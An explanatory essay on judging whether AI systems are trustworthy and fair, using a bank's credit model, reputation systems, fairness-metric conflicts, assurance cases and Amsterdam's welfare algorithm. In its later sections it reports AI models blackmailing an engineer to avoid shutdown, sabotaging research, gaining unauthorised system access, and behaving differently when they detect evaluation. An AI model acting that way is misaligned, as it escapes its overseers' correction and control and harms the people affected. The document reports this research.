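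Cohen and colleagues, however, use "trusted AI" to mean AI that its users accept. Their claim is probably false of acceptance, because people in the experiments on reliance readily accepted answers from AI systems whose record they had never seen. It is more plausible of trustworthiness. A bank should not rely on a credit model without some record of how well it performs, whether from tests or from use. But if the bank has one model and 2,000 results, a table of error rates is enough. Trust models are most useful when there are many possible partners, few outcomes for each, and reports from strangers to weigh.

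The paper also discusses "inverse trust", in which a system estimates how far its users trust it, for example from how often they hand it decisions, and changes its behaviour to earn more trust. This could go wrong at the bank, where officers who follow the flags because of a policy would look like officers who trust them. A system that adapts to win more delegation might also learn only to seem reliable. Cohen and colleagues accept that trust modelling cannot remove every fear about AI, and would ideally combine it with work on ethics.

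### What a good record leaves out

In the bank's trial, the credit model wrongly flagged 210 of the 1,400 people who repaid. Counting these as bad outcomes and the other 1,190 as good ones gives a reliability estimate of 0.85, whether the wrongful flags are spread evenly or 180 of them fall on group A and 30 on group B. In the second case, keeping a separate record for each group would reveal the disparity, with estimates of 0.70 for group A and 0.96 for group B. A trust model can therefore help detect unfairness, but only if someone decides to record the groups and treat a difference between them as a fault.

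A record on one task may also be weak evidence of reliability on another. Chishti and colleagues imagine two agents competing to check software that controls $10 million for security flaws. The first has completed 500 debugging jobs, and automated tests confirmed a 92 per cent success rate. The second has completed only 50 debugging jobs but also 30 security audits, 85 per cent of which human experts judged successful. If each agent had a single score, the first would probably rank higher. Chishti and colleagues would instead keep a separate record for each kind of work and give more weight to outcomes that experts had checked. This makes sense, but somebody must still decide which tasks are similar enough to share a record.

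Counting every job equally, whatever its value, causes a further problem. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) points out that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk jobs. In the beta system, an agent that completed 99 jobs worth $10 each and then stole $10,000 on the hundredth would still have an estimated reliability of 0.98. Weighting outcomes by value would lower the score after the theft, but it would not have warned the victim.

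Even a genuine record is a poor guide to rare disasters. After 1,000 jobs without a failure, the formula gives an expected failure rate of about 1 in 1,000. That rate is very good for checking payslips but worryingly high if one failure could cost $10 million. Tests cannot always provide the missing evidence, because an agent may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which language models recognised that they were being evaluated or tailored their behaviour to the evaluation.

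### AI agents that hire other agents

Language models have revived the original problem, because AI agents can now pass work to agents they did not build. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a framework for this delegation. They treat reputation as an agent's public record and trust as a private judgement about a particular task, so an agent with an excellent reputation may still not meet the requirements of a risky task.

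Their framework would use such judgements to give well-regarded agents more freedom. An agent with little standing would face spending limits and compulsory supervision, and an agent whose reputation fell suddenly would lose its access to data and tools. They also want agents to break a job into pieces small enough for somebody to check each result. If the bank can easily verify a piece, it needs to know much less about the agent that produced it.

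The bank has more difficulty checking the work when the checker passes part of it to a third agent. The bank may have no contract with that agent and no view of what it does. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the checker monitor the third agent and send the bank a signed report. The bank then depends on how well the checker supervises others, which is a different skill from confirming incomes. The researchers suggest that an outside body could certify the checker's ability to supervise. Their paper contains no experiment to test the proposed framework.

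Two other teams have run experiments. In *Σ-Mem*, Feng, Yang and Poria (2026) gave a central language model a memory of how reliable its peers had been. The peers were three models, one good at mathematics, one at questions about documents and one at programming. All three answered each question, and the central model chose between their answers and then learned which were correct. The memory scored each peer by its past successes and failures, with more weight on recent questions and on those similar to the current one. It also recorded which peers tended to be right or wrong together, because agreement between models that share the same errors is weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

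The memory helped most after a clear change in which peer was reliable. In the test with the strongest change, the accuracy of the smallest central model rose from 46.22 to 71.10 per cent. But when half the history reflected the old pattern and half the new one, four of the five central models did worse with the memory than without it. On six unfamiliar benchmarks, choosing a peer from the memory alone was right about 60.7 per cent of the time, compared with 59.1 per cent for a simple majority vote. The memory depends on someone revealing the correct answers, and a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults.

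In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents use trust scores well. Five agents negotiated over a series of 20 projects. A deal needed four votes, and one agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. After each game, the agents assessed one another. In one version, they counted each other's good and bad actions, and the beta formula turned the counts into scores, using a forgetting factor of 0.9.

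By the fifth game in the main setting, the honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82.5 per cent of assessments under every method. Its beta score, however, stayed close to 0.5, about what a newcomer would have had, because the agents reported little bad conduct. It stood out only because the honest agents' scores had risen to between 0.75 and 0.80.

Knowing the scores did not significantly increase the number of deals. Some agents assumed that a proposal would fail because the saboteur would reject it, so they voted against it too, although the four honest votes would have been enough to pass it. When the researchers added explicit advice on how to use the scores, agents running on Grok-4.1-Fast had an agreement rate up to 23 percentage points higher than agents without scores. Random scores with the same advice brought no significant gain, so the information in the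 scores mattered. Gemini-2.5-Flash produced the most accurate scores but benefited less. Agents running on two other models already reached agreement in more than 94 per cent of games without scores, which left little room for improvement.

### Ratings on a public blockchain

A much larger, uncontrolled trial is under way on public blockchains, ledgers that many computers maintain together so that no single owner can rewrite them. ERC-8004, the "Trustless Agents" protocol, went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026 and on BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later. "Trustless" means that users should not have to trust a central operator.

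The protocol has three registries. The identity registry gives an AI agent a number and a link to a file that describes its services. The reputation registry stores customer ratings. The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, but it was not yet running on these blockchains when Xiong, Li and colleagues collected their data for *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026). The data included every registration and rating up to 13 May 2026, for a total of 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings.

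| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a service endpoint | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

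Most registrations were placeholders. On Ethereum, 53 per cent had no link to a file. Xiong and colleagues' summary describes the service endpoints, the addresses at which others can reach an agent, as live, but they counted those declared in files, so the share of working agents may be even lower. An owner can also sell an identity or link it to a different file, and the old ratings stay attached, so a buyer could acquire a good record without doing the work.

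The ratings have several faults as a guide to reliability. One is that they don't all measure the same thing. Reviewers can enter almost any number with any label, and have used the field for scores out of 5, scores out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars. For 159 agents that declared registrations on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, scores on one chain had almost no correlation with scores on the other.

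A single reviewer can also move an average to any value. If an agent has $n$ ratings with a mean of $m$, one further rating of $(n+1)\tau-nm$ moves the mean to $\tau$. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that mean to zero. The beta system doesn't have this weakness, because each report counts as at most one outcome. Capping each rating at 100 would still leave many averages easy to raise. Among ratings that appeared to use a scale of 0 to 100, the typical agent needed only one more perfect score to reach an average of 90.

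Reviewers don't have to show that they ever used the agent. At least 98.7 per cent of ratings on each blockchain had no proof of payment and no link to a task. The only firm rule is that an agent's owner or operator cannot rate it, and an owner can get around this by opening another account. On Base, the median agent with traceable income had received $0.70, about 259 times the cost of one false rating. These sums are tiny, but a false rating would cost the same if agents began to handle large ones.

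Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers as coordinated fakes if their accounts' first money came from the same source, directly or through other accounts. A shared source suggests coordination but does not prove it, because honest customers could have funded their accounts from the same exchange. The behaviour of some groups is harder to explain innocently. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 linked reviewers wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, and nearly three-quarters of the scores were exactly 70. The method also did not cover accounts funded through smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). One operator used such a contract to fund 80 accounts on Base. Each gave a perfect score to ten agents, and 79 of the accounts then became inactive.

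Among agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, the ratings flagged as fake typically raised scores by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered them by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. The researchers did not examine whether anyone lost money by relying on the ratings.

The protocol's designers never presented the raw average as a measure of trust. They warned about fake identities and expected other services to select reviewers, interpret the labels and calculate better scores. At least one service, Helixa, already calculates its own. This is a reasonable division of labour, but Xiong and colleagues found no established system for judging the reviewers, and better arithmetic cannot supply evidence that customers never gave. They recommend six changes:

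1. Define one test of whether an agent is active, and hide the others from searches.
2. Give each label a fixed unit and range, and create a standard overall rating.
3. Replace the average with a median or a similar measure, and limit each reviewer's influence. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.
4. Require proof of a payment or a completed task, or at least count ratings with and without proof separately.
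5. Make influence cost more as the stakes rise, for example through a deposit that a dishonest reviewer would lose.
6. Group reviewers by their source of money, limit each group's influence, and extend the ban on rating one's own agent to accounts with the same source.

Nobody has tested the six together, and several would do little alone. A median resists one extreme rating, but rated agents on Base average only about four ratings, so five false ones could determine the median for less than two cents. An owner could provide proof of payment by paying the agent from a second account, which costs little because the money comes back. Grouping accounts by their source of money would catch careless owners but not those who use several exchanges. Deposits would make an attack more expensive but would also discourage honest customers, who gain almost nothing by leaving a review.

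## From a principle to a test: where the translation fails

Guidelines, certificates, explanations and trust models can help reveal unfair treatment only if somebody has already decided what counts as unfair. The bank has to take five steps to get from the value of fairness to a justified claim about its credit model.

| Step | What the bank writes down | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | The system is fair | People disagree about what fairness means |
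| Requirement | Creditworthy people in groups A and B face the same risk of a wrongful flag | Other kinds of unfairness drop out |
| Metric | The share of good payers flagged in each group | Another reasonable metric gives the opposite verdict |
| Test result | The shares measured in a trial | The data are wrong, or the trial is too small |
| Claim about use | The system will treat next year's applicants fairly | Next year differs from the trial |

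People can carry out every step carefully and still reach a false claim, because each step after the first relies on an assumption that was not in the step before it.

### What the requirement leaves out

A fair bank might apply the same rules to everyone, treat equally creditworthy people alike, give both groups a similar share of its loans, or give every refused applicant a proper hearing. The bank in the table has chosen to treat equally creditworthy people alike, but only when deciding whom to flag. It could still charge group A more interest, take longer over its applications or ignore its appeals. The figures also leave out people who never apply because they expect a refusal.

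The requirement also determines which groups the bank compares. Suppose the bank compares men with women and younger people with older people, and there are 100 good payers in each of the four combinations. The model wrongly flags 20 young women, 10 young men, 10 older women and 20 older men. The rate is 15 per cent for women, men, younger people and older people, so the model passes both comparisons. Yet a young woman is twice as likely as a young man to be wrongly flagged.

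Even a good requirement has little effect if nobody enforces it. Catapang (2026), in *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, proposes that an AI project pass three "gates" at each stage of a system's life, from collecting data to monitoring after release. A metric gate sets thresholds for performance and safety, a governance gate covers law, rights and procedure, and an eco gate limits carbon emissions and water use. If a model misses a threshold, the developers' release software can block the new version or restore the old one. This would make it harder for a manager with a deadline to approve a model that fails, but somebody still has to choose the metric and the threshold. Catapang has published a plan for evaluating the gates but no results.

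### Fairness metrics that conflict

Suppose the supplier delivers a new version of the credit model and the bank tries it on the same 2,000 applicants. In both groups, 60 per cent of the people the model flags would default, and it flags 60 per cent of the people who would default. A manager could reasonably call this equal treatment.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would default | 400 | 200 |
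| Defaulters flagged | 240 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
| All applicants flagged | 400 | 200 |
| Share of flags that are right | 60% | 60% |
| Good payers wrongly flagged | 160 of 600 (26.7%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |

The model wrongly flags creditworthy people in group A at nearly three times the rate of those in group B. It therefore fails the bank's requirement, even though it scores the same for both groups on two other measures.

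The same thing happened with COMPAS, an American score for the risk of reoffending. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both findings were correct and that one followed from the other. In the data, which covered 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended.

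Chouldechova defines four criteria. Calibration means a given score reflects the same risk in each group. Predictive parity, Northpointe's criterion, means the same share of flags is correct in each group. Error rate balance, ProPublica's criterion, means the groups have equal rates of wrongful flags and equal rates of missed cases. Statistical parity means the model flags the same share of each group.

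The conflict follows from counting. Let $p$ be the share of a group that would default, PPV (positive predictive value) the share of flags that are right, and FNR (false negative rate) the share of defaulters whom the model misses. In a group of $N$ people, the model correctly flags $pN(1-\text{FNR})$. For every correct flag there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the $(1-p)N$ good payers gives the false positive rate, FPR:

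$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\times(1-\text{FNR})$$

For group A this is $\frac{0.4}{0.6}\times\frac{0.4}{0.6}\times 0.6=0.267$, and for group B it is $\frac{0.2}{0.8}\times\frac{0.4}{0.6}\times 0.6=0.10$. The last two factors are the same in both groups, so the whole difference comes from the default rates. If those rates differ, a model cannot satisfy both predictive parity and error rate balance unless it wrongly flags no one or catches no defaulters.

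A more accurate model would make the conflict less harmful. If 80 per cent of flags were right in both groups, the share of good payers wrongly flagged would fall to 10 per cent in group A and 3.75 per cent in group B. A good payer in group A would still be 2.7 times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in group B.

The bank could equalise the two rates by raising the predicted risk at which it flags people in group A. If it wrongly flagged only 10 per cent of good payers there, and 60 per cent of flags were still right, it would catch 90 of the group's 400 defaulters instead of 240. Flags at the higher cut-off would probably be right more often, but a flag would then indicate a different likelihood of default in each group. With separate cut-offs, the bank would also treat some people with the same predicted risk differently because of their group, which discrimination law may forbid.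 The bank could also equalise the rates by wrongly flagging another 133 good payers in group B, which would help nobody.

The equation cannot determine who should bear the harm from mistakes. Equal rates of wrongful flags mean that a creditworthy person in group A is no more likely to be refused than one in the other group, even though people in group A default more often. Predictive parity lets an officer treat every flag as equally strong evidence, and it limits the losses the bank may pass on to other borrowers. Choosing between them also means deciding how far the bank should correct for the causes of group A's higher default rate, such as lower wages or past discrimination.

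Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept and that the harm depends on how an organisation uses the score. Suppose the bank lends to everyone but charges flagged applicants 5 percentage points more interest. Because 26.7 per cent of good payers in group A are flagged, compared with 10 per cent in group B, good payers in group A would pay on average 0.83 points more. If a flag instead led to an offer of free debt advice, the same difference could favour group A. When a flag can lead the bank to refuse a creditworthy person a loan, equal rates of wrongful flags seem the better measure, but that is an argument about what the bank owes applicants.

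### Measuring something nobody can see

Somebody at the bank has to define default, which the example has so far treated as a plain fact. The definition might be three missed payments within two years. The bank then uses default to measure creditworthiness, which nobody can observe directly. Social scientists call such a quantity a construct. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) give socioeconomic status, teacher effectiveness and the risk of reoffending as other examples. They argue that many of the harms discussed in research on unfair computer systems come from a mismatch between the construct and how it was measured.

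Suppose the bank's staff quietly reschedule loans for long-standing customers, most of whom are in group B. If 100 people in group B avoided a recorded default this way, the group's true default rate would be 0.30 instead of the recorded 0.20. Half of the recorded difference between the groups would then come from the bank's leniency, and a model trained on the records would learn it as a difference in risk. Reoffending data have a similar weakness because they usually record arrests, which depend partly on where the police patrol.

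Jacobs and Wallach treat construct validity as the degree to which a measurement captures the construct it is supposed to capture, and divide it into seven parts. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies their scheme to language models that grade the output of other models, and describes four of the parts roughly as follows.

| Part | General question | Question for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Content validity | Does the measure cover all relevant aspects of the construct? | Does "three missed payments" separate illness from unwillingness to pay? |
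| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other measures of the same construct? | Do people with recorded defaults also fall behind on rent and bills? |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related things that people can observe? | Does a default today predict trouble with later loans? |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it fit what people already know about the construct? | Do defaults rise when people lose their jobs? |

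The other three parts are face validity (whether the measure looks plausible at all), discriminant validity (whether it avoids picking up something else, such as the strictness of a branch), and consequential validity (what effects using it has). For example, if the bank starts to judge branches by recorded defaults, managers have a reason to reschedule more loans, which makes the measure worse.

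Measurements also need to be reliable, meaning that repeating them gives similar results. If the bank used a language model to judge whether refusal letters were respectful, the same letter might pass one day and fail the next. A stable grader could still be invalid, for instance if it always rated longer letters as more respectful. Raza and colleagues point out that even a multiple-choice test can give different scores for the same model, depending on whether the tester compares the probabilities the model assigns to the answers or reads the answer it writes.

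Jacobs and Wallach regard fairness as a contested construct. They argue that disputes about fairness metrics are often disagreements about what fairness is, which more statistics cannot settle. ProPublica and Northpointe could have agreed on every number in the COMPAS data and still disagreed about whether the score was fair.

### What a test without failures rules out

Suppose the bank also uses a language model to summarise application files. The bank checks the summaries of 300 files for one serious mistake, attributing another customer's debts to the applicant, and finds none.

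If the model made this mistake in 1 per cent of files, the chance of seeing no mistakes in 300 independent tests would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5 per cent. So at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the test cannot rule out a failure rate just below 1 per cent. At a bank with 50,000 applications a year, the model could then attribute somebody else's debts to up to about 500 applicants a year. The beta formula used in trust models gives a lower figure for the same record, about 0.33 per cent, because it estimates the expected rate rather than the highest rate the evidence allows.

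As a rule of thumb, $n$ independent tests without a failure rule out failure rates above roughly $3/n$. To show that the mistake happens less than once in 10,000 files, the bank would need about 30,000 such tests.

The tests also have to be independent. If the bank produced its 300 files by changing the names and amounts in 30 originals, and the model handles all versions of an original the same way, the bank has in effect run only 30 tests. The highest plausible failure rate is then about 9.5 per cent. The files must also resemble the ones the bank receives. A test on neatly typed applications, however large, gives little information about handwritten ones.

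Small groups cause a related problem. If the trial included only 30 good payers from a minority and the model wrongly flagged three of them, the measured rate would be 10 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2 to 27 per cent. The bank could not tell whether the model treated the minority as well as group B or nearly as badly as group A.

Developers of language models also face the risk of contamination, where test questions appear in the model's training data. Raza and colleagues would discard a benchmark result once contamination reached 40 per cent. Below that level, contaminated questions could still make a model look better than it is.

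### From tested parts to a system in use

An AI agent that processes loan applications might take 100 steps for each one, such as opening files, copying figures and sending requests. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time and failures are independent, the agent completes every step correctly for only 37 per cent of applications ($0.99^{100}$). To process 99 per cent of applications without an error, it would need to succeed at each step 99.99 per cent of the time.

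The overall success rate also depends on whether failures at different steps are independent. The agent could handle 99 per cent of applications correctly if all the failures fell on the same difficult ones, but it could make one error in every application if they never coincided. If a second program immediately caught and corrected nine out of ten errors, each step would in effect be 99.9 per cent reliable and the whole process would succeed 90 per cent of the time. The bank therefore has to test the whole process, because the success rates of individual steps are compatible with almost any overall result. Raza and colleagues assess agents this way, on complete sequences of actions, including how they recover from errors.

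The people who review a model's output are also part of the system, and a test of the model alone cannot detect their effect. Suppose the bank's officers review every flag and clear 40 of the 160 wrongly flagged people in group A and 40 of the 80 in group B, perhaps because they find group B's paperwork more familiar. The review helps both groups, but the bank still wrongly refuses 20 per cent of good payers in group A and 5 per cent in group B. Group A's rate is now four times group B's, up from less than three times before the review.

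Conditions also change after the test. Li and colleagues describe developers testing self-driving cars at night and in rain because a system built for sunshine may fail in other conditions. A lender cannot simulate the next recession so easily. Suppose a recession raises the default rate to 50 per cent in group A and 40 per cent in group B. The model still catches 60 per cent of defaulters in each group, and still wrongly flags 26.7 per cent of good payers in group A and 10 per cent in group B. About 69 per cent of flags would then be correct in group A and 80 per cent in group B, so the model would have lost predictive parity even though nobody had changed it.

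Users change too. An officer who read every file in January may have stopped by June if most of the flags seemed right, and applicants may learn to move debts to accounts the bank cannot see. Suppliers also replace models. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) uses 300,000 real conversations to measure how the values Claude models express, such as warmth or rigour, vary by version and language. A bank that tested one version in English would need fresh evidence before using the next version to answer customers in Spanish. Catapang writes that most organisations put much more effort into releasing a model than into monitoring it afterwards.

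### Training a model on written principles

No test can cover every situation, so developers want models that also behave well in untested ones. Anthropic tries to achieve this partly by training its models on the principles themselves and the reasons for them, which it has written down in a document called Claude's constitution.

In fictional scenarios, models from several companies, including Anthropic, sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) later traced Claude's failures mainly to gaps in its safety training. Nearly all of that training had consisted of ordinary conversations, whereas in the scenarios the model acted on its own with tools such as email.

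The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and then measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios, which tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They measured the training data in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Extra training data | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI resists the temptation | 30 million tokens | 15% |
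| Similar scenarios in which it also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More scenarios with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice | 3 million | about 1% |

The researchers wanted examples with better reasons, so they told the model to weigh honesty, rules and human oversight while writing them, then deleted these instructions before training. For the advice conversations, a Claude model also compared each draft answer with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it. Without this rewriting, misbehaviour was 19 per cent, so the quality of the answers accounted for most of the benefit.

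The advice data are the most interesting part because they looked so little like the test, with the user facing the dilemma and the AI only discussing it. The model trained on them also did better on a broader automated audit than models trained on scenarios resembling the test, which improved on the test but not as much elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training had included such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in very different situations it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on near copies of a test is risky because it hides a problem without removing much of it. The bank would make the same mistake if it adjusted its credit model until the figures for its 2,000 trial applicants looked fair.

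In other experiments, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a limited set of situations, worked mostly with smaller models and don't fully understand why the methods work. They also found that even Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers when asked what it thought and what Claude thought, which suggests that the model had not entirely adopted the character in the documents.

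OpenAI had less success with a related method. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the right action, another on 230,000 about AIs that choose the wrong one, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason about mathematics and code. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked as expected. On more realistic conversations, the copies trained on good and bad examples mostly scored about the same. When the models acted as agents, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

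The two results don't flatly contradict each other. OpenAI used another team's fictional scenarios and deliberately left out safety training, while Anthropic used its own constitution, emphasized reasons more and added further training. But the results show that the benefit depends on details nobody yet understands well.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) offers more encouraging evidence. In the experiment, AI agents invented training methods against ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in audits lasting several turns of conversation, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But each of the ten failures already had a public benchmark, so the experiment cannot show whether the approach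 would work on failures that nobody has learned to measure.

In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He had some reason to stress the problem, because he was explaining the need for his team's work on the inside of models. But he works at the company that reported the successes in May, and other evidence from Anthropic supports his claim. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security testing in 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both poor operational security and the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

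Training on principles therefore looks like a good way to build a model, but it seems to prove little about the result, so a bank whose supplier used the method would still have to test the model.

### An assurance case for the bank

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft, where they are usually called safety cases. The writer must set out every step between the evidence and the claim, so a reader can see which step to doubt, although the format cannot make weak evidence strong.

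Suppose the bank learns that its officers clear too few wrongful flags in group A. It gives them the applicants' full records and 40 minutes for each file, then runs another trial in which it lends to everyone and the officers only record what they would have decided. It then claims that in 2027 its wrongful refusal rate for creditworthy applicants will be at most 6 percentage points higher in group A than in group B. The argument for this claim has four parts.

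1. Comparing wrongful refusals is the right test of fairness for these loans. The evidence is a decision signed by the head of lending, after meetings with refused applicants from both groups.
2. The bank records defaults in the same way for both groups. An outside auditor has checked 200 files, including rescheduled loans.
3. The system met the limit in the trial. The officers would have refused 48 of the 600 good payers in group A (8 per cent) and 40 of the 800 in group B (5 per cent). The gap is 3 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.4 to 5.6.
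4. The applicants, officers and model in 2027 will resemble those in the trial. The supplier has promised to announce updates, and an analyst will compare new applicants with the trial group every month.

The fourth part is the weakest. In the trial, the officers had plenty of time and knew that somebody would compare their decisions with the outcomes. If the bank gets busy and they return to their old habits, the gap will go back to 15 points. The bank might not notice, because in normal business it never learns which refused applicants would have repaid. Neither the supplier's promise nor the monthly comparison of applicants would reveal that the gap had returned.

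The bank could strengthen the argument by recording how long officers spend on each file and by lending to a random one in 20 of the applicants the model flags, whatever the officer thinks. With 600 flagged applicants, that would mean 30 loans and about 18 defaults. The defaults would cost the bank money, and 30 loans a year would give only a rough estimate, but without such a sample the bank has no direct evidence about its wrongful refusals.

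Critics of assurance cases, notably the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, argue that they invite confirmation bias. A person whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to explain away evidence that it isn't. The standard example is a British Nimrod patrol plane that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed from the start that a type with some 30 years of service must be safe, and had missed the hazard that probably caused the fire.

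The bank's case would be open to the same criticism if the team that bought the model also wrote the argument. The bank could ask a second team, with equal access to the data, to argue that the system is unfair, and could decide before the trial which results would make it withdraw the claim. Catapang's evaluation plan sets its criteria for success in advance for this reason, and Raza and colleagues want anyone who combines scores into a single figure to declare and justify the weights before seeing the results. The 6-point limit would be much less credible if the bank had picked it after calculating that the interval ended at 5.6.

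The evaluation framework that Raza and colleagues proposed in September 2026 could supply better evidence for such arguments. It converts different test results into bands from 0 (unacceptable) to 4 (excellent) and reports each of its eight dimensions separately, with a confidence interval. If no suitable test exists for a dimension, the framework marks it as not applicable to distinguish a missing test from a failed one. An additional layer assesses the tests themselves, including their validity and reproducibility. Besides its limit for unsafe actions, the framework caps an agent's human oversight score at 1 out of 4 if the agent asks for confirmation in fewer than 80 per cent of the cases where it should.

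An assessor using the framework would probably have caught a small sample or an invalid measure, but somebody would still have to choose between the fairness metrics.

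## What happened when systems were put to use

The city of Amsterdam followed most of the usual advice on responsible AI when it built a model to screen welfare applications, then tried it on real applicants. New York City has required employers to publish bias audits of some hiring software since July 2023. In 2026, developers of AI agents disclosed a series of incidents in which their agents did things nobody wanted, and outside testers began to publish how often different agents cheat. In all three cases, people can now compare the checks made in advance with what happened in use.

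### Amsterdam's Smart Check

While using algorithms to look for fraud, Dutch authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefits fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The national government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam wanted to avoid those mistakes with its own system, Smart Check, which it began designing in 2019. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reprints an investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* presents the analysis behind it.

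When somebody in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and sends suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to take over this screening from the caseworker. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of investigations, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It also expected to save €2.4 million a year.

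City staff trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file, to calculate a risk score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators. The city chose a readable type of model, an explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate contributions from the inputs. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes.

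The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of 15 welfare recipients and advocates, did not. Although its comments led the city to use fewer inputs and stop using age, the council called for an end to the experiment in March 2022. It argued that checking everyone with an algorithm was "disproportionate" when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

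The city also had to choose a measure of fairness. It chose the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
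| Share of applicants with sound applications wrongly flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants were about 30 per cent more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged on the city's measure, and about 70 per cent more likely when only people with sound applications are counted. The gap is smaller on the city's measure because it divides wrongful flags by everyone in the group, and a larger share of non-Dutch applications in these data did need investigation. If the city had cut the non-Dutch figure on its measure to 13.7 per cent, a non-Dutch applicant with a sound application would still have had about a 34 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged, compared with 26 per cent for a Dutch applicant.

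### A correction that did not last

The city tested the first version on real applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Besides the gap for non-Dutch applicants, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured the bias of its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

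To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave applications that had needed investigation more weight if the applicant had a Western nationality and less if the applicant had a non-Western one. They did the reverse for sound applications. This weakened the link in the training data between non-Western nationality and errors. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of both groups, and in internal tests it was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

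The developers did not try to correct other differences. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and the correction widened that gap. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods.

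In 2023 the city ran a pilot on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. Lighthouse Reports dates it to June to August, while the City of Amsterdam had announced it for April to July in its public register of algorithms. The results were poor:

- The model flagged more people than the old process had, although the city had built it to flag fewer.
- It was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation.
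- Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged.
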